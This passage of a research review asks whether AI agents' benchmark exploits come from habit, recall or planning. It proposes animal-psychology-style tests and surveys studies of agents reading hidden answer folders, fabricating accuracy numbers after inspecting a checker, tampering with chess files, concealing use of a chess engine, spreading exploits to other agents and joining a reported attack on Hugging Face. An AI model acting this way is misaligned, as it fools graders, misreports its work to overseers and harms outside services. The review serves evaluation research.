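| The user clearly forbids exploits | Little or no effect | Perhaps a partial effect, if the wording makes the trick less likely to come up | The agent stops if it wants to satisfy the user, but may continue if it wants the score |

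A real agent may combine these cases. For instance, it could recall a trick from its training data and use it because it expects the trick to raise its score. The idea would come from recall, but the choice to use it would still be goal-directed.

A prohibition is a weak test of whether an exploit is goal-directed, because almost any response is consistent with some goal. Counting failed tries is more useful, but it can't distinguish planning from a memorized chain of steps.

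The order of the attempts can also be ambiguous. The agent in Gui's study that searched Linux's version history, then the network and then the disk may have been ruling out possibilities or working through a familiar list. An evaluator could check by giving some agents early evidence that the network is unavailable. A planning agent should then skip to the disk, whereas one following a list would probably try the network anyway.

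Evaluators often repair the flaw to see what happens, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends reporting whether the behaviour persists. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a small model on maths problems whose prompts contained a hint with the answer. The model learned to copy the hint, and failed when the hint was missing or wrong. Its score therefore depended on the hint, but a copying habit and a deliberate choice would both produce this failure. If an exploit persists after a repair, the cause could be a habit, or the agent might not know about the repair.

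### How psychologists separate habits from goals

Animal psychologists face the same difficulty. A rat may press a lever because it wants food and expects pressing to produce it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger the movement. The two cases look identical as long as pressing produces food that the rat wants. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) argue in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that researchers can tell them apart only when the usual link between action and result no longer holds.

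Outcome devaluation changes how much the animal wants the result. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the food earned by pressing, and a control group an aversion to the free food. In a final test without any food, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group. Since both groups had an aversion, a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Because the test included no food, the rats also couldn't have learned during it that pressing now brought something unpleasant.

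Contingency degradation changes whether an action helps to produce a result, without changing the result's value. Researchers measure this link as ΔP, the probability of the result after the action minus its probability without the action. In an experiment described in *Cortical glutamate and GABA are related to compulsive behaviour*, people won 20 pence on 60% of key presses and nothing when they didn't press, so ΔP was 0.6. Later the program also paid out 60% of the time without a key press. Money still followed key presses as often as before, but pressing no longer made winning more likely, so ΔP was zero. Someone who presses in order to win money should then press less.

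Results from these tests vary. According to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, animals respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after extensive training, as though the action had become a habit. But *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* reports that many studies found no habit even after extensive training. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) gave 50 students four times as much practice with one key as with another. They then changed ΔP from 0.6 to −0.3, so that pressing made a reward less likely. For both keys, pressing fell from about 90% of opportunities to fewer than 40%. Repetition alone evidently doesn't turn every action into a habit, so a model that has used an exploit thousands of times in training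 may still be choosing it for its effect.

### A devaluation test for exploits

The devaluation test described here and the contingency test that follows are proposals, not published experiments. Both need an agent that already uses exploits and remembers earlier tasks.

The agent works through a series of small programming tasks and receives separate scores for correctness and speed on each. Each scorer has its own flaw. Once the agent regularly exploits both flaws, the evaluator makes identical copies of it, including its memory. Half of the copies then read in the project's notes that nobody uses the speed score any more, while the other half read this about the correctness score. The notes do not mention exploits.

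All the copies then receive new tasks with the same flaws, but they see no scores, just as the rats received no food in the final test. Each task allows a limited number of commands, so every exploit leaves fewer for the rest of the task. Without this limit, an agent might continue with a useless exploit because it would lose nothing by doing so.

Suppose the agent used the speed exploit in 60% of runs before the notes changed. Afterwards, the rate is 20% among copies told that the speed score is unused and 50% among those told that a different score is unused. The drop from 60% to 50% may only mean that any remark about scoring makes the agent more careful. But the 30-point difference between the groups depends on which score lost its value. If the exploit were a habit, both groups should use it at about the same rate.

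An agent might also fail to change its behavior because it missed the note or didn't believe it. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, for example, a model told that humans would review its reasoning sometimes decided this was a bluff. Heyes and Dickinson warn that a lack of change may mean only that the experimenter manipulated the wrong thing.

Experiments with people have run into this problem. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed studies in which participants ate one food until they were full and then continued to press the key that earned it. Participants were more likely to seem to act out of habit if the food had lost less of its appeal to them. Some may have wanted food for later. When the researchers used money instead of food and made one result cost participants money, far fewer seemed to act out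 of habit.

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues recommend checking each participant as well as the group average. This is easier with a language model, since the evaluator can copy an agent just before the test and ask the copy which scores still matter. The question then can't influence the agent under test. The evaluator should also check that the agent can give up other goals when they lose their value. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), GPT-5 was even more likely than people to persist with a goal after a better one became available.

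Obedience is harder to rule out. An agent told that the speed score is unused may conclude that its user doesn't want it to spend time on speed. It would then give up the exploit to comply with the user, whether or not it was ever trying to raise the score. That behavior would still be goal-directed, but the goal would be to do what the user wants.

The closest published experiment puts the two goals in conflict. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer the opposite style, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. If the model follows the grader, each copy should write in the style it was told the grader rewards, which can't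 be an attempt to please users because it was told they prefer the other style.

Højmark and colleagues used training documents because a model may disbelieve an odd claim in its prompt or recognize it as a test. They also used the method to test honesty. A late version of OpenAI's o3 without safety training broke a promise in either 87% or 9% of runs, depending on what the documents said the grader rewards. The documents change which action the model expects to earn a reward, but not the value of the reward, so the experiment is more like a contingency test than a devaluation test.

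An agent can also pass a devaluation test without planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an animal could store which results usually follow from each action and look up their current value when it acts. An agent might have learned that a certain edit leads to a high score, and stop making the edit when the score becomes worthless. It would not need to understand why the edit works or be able to find another way to get the score. To test for planning, the evaluator has to change how actions lead to the score.

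### A contingency test for exploits

For a harness exploit, ΔP is the pass rate with the exploit minus the pass rate without it. The proposed test has three phases, and the evaluator sets the pass rates in each phase by changing the tasks and the scorer.

| Phase | Pass rate with the exploit | Pass rate without it | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit helps | 90% | 30% | +0.6 |
| Exploit makes no difference | 90% | 90% | 0 |
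| Exploit does harm | 30% | 90% | −0.6 |

The tasks start out hard. In the middle phase they look much the same but are easy enough for the agent to pass without cheating. The exploit still works in this phase, whereas a repair would disable it. In the last phase, the scorer rejects most submissions that contain the exploit. Nobody tells the agent about these changes, so it has to notice them from its results rather than follow an instruction.

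An agent that uses the exploit on every task would never find out that honest work now succeeds. Some tasks in each phase should therefore lack the flaw, so that the agent has to try them honestly. A few are enough to show a large difference in how often honest work succeeds. With five such tasks, the chance that at least four pass is about 92% if honest attempts pass 90% of the time, and about 3% if they pass 30% of the time. The evaluator can again ask a copy of the agent how often each approach succeeds, to check whether the agent has noticed the difference.

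Roth and colleagues' Wordle games would be a convenient starting point, at least for the three of their five models that came to rely on the hidden answer file. An evaluator could make the later games so easy that the file gave no advantage.

Even in the middle phase, a goal-directed agent that aims to finish quickly may have a reason to keep using the exploit, because copying an answer is often less work than finding one. The evaluator should match the number of commands that the two approaches need, or at least report it. The difference in effort matters less in the last phase, because an agent that uses the exploit now loses most of its passes.

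The last phase can also test for a more reflex-like response. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned to peck at a light that signalled food. The researchers then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked, so the light stopped signalling food and the pecking died out. Food then followed the light again, which brought the pecking back. The pigeon repeated this cycle even though it got more food when it didn't peck. If an agent returns to a harmful exploit each time its honest work starts to succeed, it is probably responding to the scorer in a similar way. A goal-directed agent that had noticed the pattern should keep working honestly.

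### Textbook answers and suspected tests

Both tests work better with a newly built harness that uses its own file formats and scoring rules. An agent can't have memorized an exploit for such a harness, though it may know others that work on the same principle.

A model may also have read about experiments like these, so an agent that reads that a score is now worthless might behave as the subject of a devaluation experiment is supposed to. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses the same problem in studies that describe AI agents as anxious or addicted. Such an agent may only be producing the response that its training text leads one to expect, and none of the 43 studies the paper examined ruled this out.

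They suggest giving the same text to models from other developers and asking them to predict the result. If the predictions are right, the result can't show whether the agent really changed or only continued the text. For behaviour learned in training, they propose a "told copy", which is the model from before that training with a description of the training in its prompt. If the told copy uses the exploit as often as the trained agent and stops using it after the same note, a written description is enough to produce the whole pattern. The result would then be little evidence of what the agent had learned from its rewards.

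The contingency test is less exposed to this problem because the agent sees only passes and failures. But an unexplained change in its results might still make an agent suspect a test and behave better than usual. Searching its reasoning for such suspicions will miss some of them. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the model had written nothing about being graded. An evaluator could therefore run the same series with changes unrelated to the exploit, such as a different time limit. If the exploit rate falls as much, the agent is probably reacting to the change rather than to the exploit's lost advantage.

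## Evidence from transcripts and changed conditions

The devaluation and contingency tests are still proposals, but researchers have changed other conditions, such as how hard the task is to do honestly or how much an agent knows about a flaw. They have also searched agents' logs for the steps that led to an exploit and the reasons the agents gave. Both kinds of evidence help test the three hypotheses, though few results fit only one.

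### When honest work gets harder

An agent that cheats to get the result should cheat more when honest work is less likely to succeed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests 13 models on multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each step has a standard and a hard version. The hard version has more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, so successful honest solutions take a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. The opportunities to cheat are the same in both versions, and the prompt doesn't mention cheating.

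Exploit rates on the standard versions ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. All 13 models had higher rates on the hard versions. Thaman concludes that models use exploits when doing so becomes simpler than solving the task honestly.

But a longer run also gives an agent more chances to find an exploit. Suppose every tool call has the same chance of leading to one. A model that cheats in a share s of runs with 12 calls would then cheat in 1 − (1 − s)^(23/12) of runs with 23 calls. The last column of the table gives the result for seven of the models.

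| Model | Standard version | Hard version | Hard version, if only the number of calls mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% | 24.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% | 21.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% | 15.5% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% | 12.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.0% |

Longer runs alone could account for the whole increase in the models that cheat most, and either undirected search or habit would produce that increase. The models that rarely cheat had larger increases than the calculation predicts, which suggests a response to difficulty, but Thaman notes that increases from a rate near zero are not significant for any single model. The calculation is also rough because it uses the same two medians for every model.

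Thaman also joined tasks into chains. Exploit rates rose sharply when chains reached five tasks and then levelled off, whereas a constant chance per call would make them climb steadily. The fifth task is the first that the benchmark grades on data the agent can't see, so agents may cheat more once they can't check their own work. However, each of the 13 models attempted only five chains of each length, so the average rate of 8.1% at length five corresponds to about five of 65 chains.

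The benchmark has clearer evidence about recall. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share their architecture and pretraining, so they presumably encode much the same tricks, yet V3's exploit rate is 0.6% and R1-Zero's is 13.9%. Encoding a trick therefore doesn't determine how often a model uses it. The two models differ in all of their later training, which for R1-Zero was reinforcement learning. That training could have produced either a habit or a goal.

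When Thaman restricted access to files and made the checks stricter, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the rate of successful solutions barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. In one run before the change, o3 found a leftover index file containing the answers and copied them in two tool calls, whereas an honest solution takes about eight. Without access to the file, o3 solved the task honestly, so it had used the exploit for convenience and not as a last resort. The small number of remaining exploits suggests that these agents mostly used openings they happened to find and seldom searched for others once those were closed.

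In ImpossibleBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, the tests contradict the task description, so a program can pass only by departing from the description. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran four current models on ImpossibleBench, and the models cheated on 78% to 100% of the tasks. The same models cheated on at most 2% of the tasks in *EVILGENIE*, where most problems have sound tests.

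An exploit on ImpossibleBench raises the chance of passing from zero to almost one, so its ΔP is close to 1, whereas ΔP is close to zero on a problem that a model can solve honestly. If agents respond to ΔP, one would expect this difference in exploit rates. But the two benchmarks also differ in other ways, and when a visible test contradicts the description, it is unclear which the user wants the agent to follow. Roth and colleagues call the behaviour on ImpossibleBench a reflex of capable coding models, which would make it a habit. A better comparison would use the same tasks with contradictory and sound tests, and count how often the agent writes code for particular test inputs in each case.

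Lyu and colleagues also found more exploits on hard problems, but during training, where the way the algorithm weighs rewards may be the cause.

### A score after every try

A SWE-bench agent doesn't see its score until the run is over. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can check their score during the run. Each agent writes a program that predicts a value from a table of data, and it can score the program on a public test set as often as it likes. Each of the three tasks contains a shortcut that improves the public score but fails on hidden data. In the first, the training data and the public test contain rows from the same sources (the same users, for example), so a program can look up a source's typical value instead of predicting it. In the second, the public test contains near-copies of training rows. In the third, the answers are random, so any program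 that reliably beats 50% has been fitted to the public test.

Two language models classified 57.1% of the submissions from seven agents as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the first task, 72.5% on the second and 16.3% on the third. The shortcuts the agents used are in the data, and the scorer works as designed, so many of these cases are reward hacking but not clear harness exploits.

The instructions tell the agent to change its program, score it, keep the change if the score improves and undo it otherwise. A fuzzer runs much the same loop, and selection alone can lead to a shortcut. In the smallest version of the third task, the public test has 20 rows. A set of random guesses has about a 2.1% chance of getting at least 15 right. In 50 independent tries, the chance that at least one does so is about 65%. An agent that keeps its best try would then report an accuracy of 75% or more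 from random guesses alone.

The judges were instructed to count a submission as reward hacking if the program relied on the shortcut or did much worse on the hidden data, even if ordinary optimization had produced it. The 57.1% figure therefore measures how often the search ended at a shortcut, regardless of what the agent intended.

The rate also fell as the data grew, from 70.7% with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that a legitimate pattern is easier to find in more data. The rate did not follow this trend in the first task, possibly because the lookup remained the easiest way to get a good score at every data size.

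### Warnings and bans

In half of the runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule that warned the agent against methods that would not work on new data, including the kinds of shortcut they had planted. The rate of reward hacking fell from 60.2% to 54.0% with the rule. GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the drop, with its rate falling from 62.2% to 37.8%, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose from 51.1% to 59.4%. In a smaller comparison, asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

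Warnings had a much larger effect in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, which applies the earlier Wordle study's method to 89 command-line tasks. Roth and colleagues put a folder with the solution and the hidden tests into the agent's workspace and automatically recorded whether the agent opened those files. They varied one instruction in the prompt. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent used the folder.

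| Model | No warning | Avoid an unnamed flaw | Avoid an information leak | Don't open solution or test files | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

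The first column probably overstates how often agents knowingly cheated. A note in the folder explains what the files are for but doesn't forbid reading them, and an agent that opens every file in its workspace may just be looking around. The other columns are harder to explain this way, at least when the prompt names solution and test files.

Four of the five models used the folder less as the warning became more specific. This is evidence against undirected search, but it is consistent with both a habit and a plan to satisfy the user. The exception was Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose use of the folder rose from 47.7% to 59.8% with a vague warning. The warning may have drawn its attention to the flaw, but with fewer than 90 runs per prompt, the rise could also be chance.

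Some agents followed only the literal wording of an instruction. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder and reasoned that this might not rule out running the scripts in it. Claude Opus 5, warned about an information leak, opened the reference solution anyway and argued that learning the intended method was different from taking the answer. Both agents adapted their actions to the wording of the ban, which a fixed sequence of actions could not do.

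The two studies' results may differ because their rules require different things of the agent. Leaving a folder closed takes no judgement, but to follow the rule in *BAITBENCH*, an agent has to recognize that a method that improves its score is invalid and then accept a worse score.

In an older example, from early 2025, Palisade Research told agents to beat a powerful chess engine and gave them access to the game's files. Some reasoning models, including o1-preview, tampered with the game instead of trying to outplay the engine. In a replication that year with varied prompts, OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 72% of runs under the original prompt and in 12% when the prompt asked it not to. When told to win at all costs, it tried to cheat in 76% of runs, about the same as under the original prompt.

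Whether a model uses an outside tool on a test can depend on how one phrase in its instructions is defined. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that the test would measure its own ability at chess, and left a chess engine within reach. The model used the engine in all 20 runs and never disclosed this in its final answer. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as what the model can work out by its own reasoning, it used the engine in none of five runs. If the definition had made no difference, the chance that the five runs without the engine would be exactly the five with the definition is 1 in 53,130.

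The model therefore did not use the engine under all conditions. It may have read the first prompt as permission to use any available tool. If so, it wasn't cheating by its own understanding of the task, though its failure to mention the engine counts somewhat against this reading. Five runs are also too few to establish a low rate, since a model that used the engine in 45% of runs would still avoid it in all five about 5% of the time. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat. This is compatible with Hoang's result, which comes from a slightly older model and an ambiguous prompt.

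### The reasons agents give

Logs often contain the model's reasoning as well as its actions. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 72% of the exploits by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit rationale. In most of these rationales, the models described the exploit as ordinary problem-solving. One agent wrote that a folder of metadata probably held precomputed results, and that checking it first would be quicker than searching hundreds of megabytes of logs. It gave saving effort as its reason and didn't mention a higher score.

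DeepSeek-R1-Zero gave a different kind of reason when it had to train a model and report three measures of its accuracy. It read the script that checks submissions, worked out that the script only looked for the three numbers without verifying them, and made them up. It reasoned that it should prioritize a valid submission because time was short. This is fairly good evidence of planning, because the agent chose its action to suit what it had just learned about the check. Making up the numbers would have failed if the script had recalculated them.

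A reason written before an exploit shows that the model had connected the action with its effect by that point. It doesn't prove that the reason led to the action, because training can teach a model to produce an exploit and a justification together. An evaluator could test this by stopping runs just before the exploit, replacing the reasoning with different reasoning, and letting the agent continue. If the agent exploits the flaw just as often, the stated reason probably had little influence.

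The share of exploits that come with a stated reason is, by itself, weak evidence of planning. Suppose agents that plan an exploit state a reason 90% of the time, and agents that act from habit do so 70% of the time because they were trained to comment on everything they do. A stated reason then raises the odds that the agent planned the exploit by a factor of only about 1.3 (0.9 / 0.7). Interpreting the 72% requires knowing how often the same models explain their honest actions.

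Prasad and colleagues used another language model to check whether agents had shown awareness of the shortcut in the runs that both judges classified as reward hacking. Six of the seven agents had shown awareness in at least 88% of these runs, so it is unlikely that they usually reached the shortcut by blind selection without noticing it.

The paper's detailed figures support a weaker claim than its conclusion that agents frequently submitted exploits they had recognized as invalid. The paper counts an agent as aware if it named the shortcut, even if it approved of it. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its reward-hacking runs and questioned its validity in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the shortcut in 34.7% of its reward-hacking runs but submitted the solution anyway, and these runs are the strongest evidence that an agent knew its result was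 unsound. In most of DeepSeek's runs, the agent apparently saw the shortcut as a useful pattern in the data.

Agents sometimes disclose their exploits. In one of Roth and colleagues' runs without a warning, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had found the reference solution among the tests and matched its own program to it, and offered to redo the task without that file. The agent had used the flaw, but it evidently wasn't trying to pass the result off as independent work.

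In other cases the reasoning omits the exploit. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open-weight models on coding tasks whose scorer had three known exploits. As in Anthropic's study, they first gave the models synthetic documents about the test environment. All four models learned to use exploits. A language model then compared their reasoning with the submitted code. The reasoning omitted the exploit or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases for the two Qwen models and in nearly all cases for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B.

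Most of these cases were omissions, which have at least two explanations. A model might conceal an exploit, or it might have learned the exploit as a habit that involves no reasoning. The second seems quite possible here, because the reward depended on passing the tests and on the format of the reasoning, so the models gained nothing by concealing exploits. In a separate experiment, where the prompt described the exploits, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could still identify them as reward hacks after training, but it explained its own use of them as a way to prevent reward hacking.

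An agent's actions can be better evidence than what it writes. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes confirmed violations from undeserved passes that the agent may not have sought. In one confirmed case, the agent downloaded the published version of the test file it was supposed to write and asked for the exact text. The purpose of the download is clear without reading the agent's reasoning. Other undeserved passes revealed a weak verifier, but there was no evidence in the logs that the agent had tried to exploit the weakness.

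### Exploits copied from other agents

An agent can also get an exploit from another agent's work, without searching for it or remembering it from training. Hu and colleagues took sample submissions from two of their trained models and gave them to models that had not had this training. The samples had all passed the flawed scorer on other tasks. The table shows how often six of the 14 recipients then used an exploit in their own programs when the samples came from the trained version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B.

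| Recipient | 3 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 73.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 73.0% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 15.7% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, untrained | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are far more capable than the source model, yet they copied the exploit in most of their programs. GPT-5.5 is also capable but almost never copied it. The untrained version of the source model hardly ever did either, perhaps because it couldn't adapt the exploit to a new task. Hu and colleagues conclude that a model copies an exploit only if it is both able to reproduce it and disposed to use it.

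The recipients may not always have recognized what they were copying. This source's usual exploit was in a separate file that looked like ordinary test set-up. The other source, a trained Gemma model, usually put its exploit in the solution itself, where it had no apparent connection to the task, and most recipients copied it much less often. An agent that imitates its teammates' files can therefore use an exploit without intending to fool the scorer.

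Hu and colleagues also passed submissions along chains of agents, so that only the first recipient saw the source's own work. Honest solutions generally displaced the exploits on the full set of tasks, but exploits persisted in several chains on hard tasks, which a model working alone solved honestly at most half the time. A simple calculation for when exploits are still rare shows why. Suppose each agent sees k samples, and a small share x of all samples contain an exploit. An agent then sees an exploit with probability of about kx. Let θ be the probability that an agent with one such sample produces an exploit, and u the probability that an agent without one passes honestly. The share of exploits among the passing programs at the next step is about kxθ/u, so it grows if kθ/u exceeds 1.

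With five samples and θ = 0.1, for example, the factor is 0.5/u. If agents solve 80% of the tasks honestly, the factor is about 0.63 and the exploit dies out. If they solve 40%, the factor is 1.25 and the exploit spreads, even though the agents are no more inclined to copy it. More exploits on hard tasks may therefore reflect a shortage of honest solutions to copy, without any agent choosing the exploit because the task is hard.

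In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, exploits became more common from step to step, and the comments justifying them became more frequent and more persuasive. Someone who read only the last program in such a chain would see an exploit that worked on the first try and a good explanation of it, but the chain had built up both over several steps, and the last agent may have added very little.

### What happens before the exploit

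Undirected search for a rare exploit should leave many failed tries in the log. Some data come from HackBench, a collection of 169 logs that Li, Jin and colleagues assembled at Meta to test how well language models can find exploits in long runs (*Aligning Autoresearch*, 2026). The runs are attempts at machine-learning research tasks and contain a median of 264 commands, only one of which belongs to the exploit.

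The median of one command may not show that agents go straight to the flaw, because only 41 of the 169 exploits occurred naturally. For the other 128, a language model inserted exploit commands into an agent's run. The researchers did this because agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it, and their natural exploits were of only a few types, such as invented results. If 85 of the inserted exploits, just over half of the total, consist of one command, the median is one regardless of how many commands the natural exploits contain. The inserted exploits also can't show which failed attempts would have led up to them.

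The length of the runs is more useful because it limits how much blind search a single run can contain. Even if all 264 commands in a run were blind tries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of finding an exploit, only about one run in 3,800 would find it. The other tries that blind search needs would have to come from training or parallel runs.

The position of the first exploit in a run is another clue. If an exploit were equally likely at every step, the median position of first exploits would be no later than halfway through the run. If 60% of runs contained an exploit, for example, the median would be at 39% of the run. Roth and colleagues found that first exploits came earlier than this in their runs with the vaguest warning, with half of them in the first quarter of the run. They give the number of runs as 160 but list only 113 exploiting runs under that prompt, so the exact distribution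 is uncertain.

An early peak makes sense because an agent sees the folder as soon as it lists its files. In the same study, agents used the folder more often on harder tasks. Longer runs explain this less convincingly than they do in Thaman's benchmark, since most of the exploits occurred before the extra length could matter.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) found that exploits came later in the run. Human annotators examined 456 runs from three public benchmarks, a mixture of natural exploits, elicited exploits and honest work, and found reward hacking in 314 of them. Agents started exploring early, but the median first exploit attempt came 60% of the way through the run and the median first success at 76%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that agents do legitimate work before they turn to an exploit. This timing is what we would expect from a planning agent that cheats when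 honest work stalls, but there are other possible explanations. An agent may stop soon after a successful exploit, which places the exploit near the end of the run, and some exploits, such as inventing results, are only possible when there is something to submit.

The 60% median includes attempts that never succeeded and the 76% median doesn't, so the gap between them isn't necessarily a period of failed tries. If the unsuccessful attempts tended to come early, the gap would appear even if every successful exploit worked immediately. Annotators also counted repeated tries by the same route as one episode, so the data don't show how many tries an exploit took.

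There is better evidence that some attempts fail. In 43% of the cases, the annotators could not match the exploit to one of their categories of underlying flaw. About half of their notes on these cases describe attempts that relied on a feature of the workspace that the scorer ignored. The agents apparently had a wrong idea of how the scorer worked, whereas a fuzzer's failed inputs involve no such idea. Of the 314 runs with reward hacking, 80 contained more than one independent episode, so agents sometimes try a second route.

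When an exploit combined several flaws, those that exposed hidden information or let the agent change trusted files usually came first, and flaws in how the scorer handled results came last. This pattern is weaker evidence against undirected search than it seems, because an agent has to change a file before the scorer reads it. Any chain that works will therefore have roughly this order, however the agent found it.

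A more exact count of failed attempts would require a person or program to find them all. Claude Opus 5, the best of eight language models on HackBench, identified an average of 73% of the exploit commands in a run, and about 30% of the commands it flagged were not exploits. Automatic counts would therefore miss many attempts and include some false ones.

### Breadth and purpose in the same search

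The BrowseComp case has features of all three hypotheses. Prasad and colleagues cite a March 2026 report in which Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.6 located an encrypted set of answers to this benchmark. The model identified the benchmark as BrowseComp without being told, presumably using information from its training data, and then acted as if an answer key existed somewhere. But in Rogero's account, 16 of the 18 attempts failed. Someone who read only one successful run would see impressive detective work and miss the low success rate, which would be visible to the developer who started all the runs.

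The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was similar but much larger. OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and many had tasks with no permitted solution. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents explored many ways to cheat, shared their results and often duplicated each other's work. About 700 of them joined the attack. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the hardest 22%. The investigators judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. Many news reports had assumed that they wanted to steal the answers. The agents searched about as broadly as a fuzzing campaign, but they chose what to try based on what they might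 learn about the scorer.
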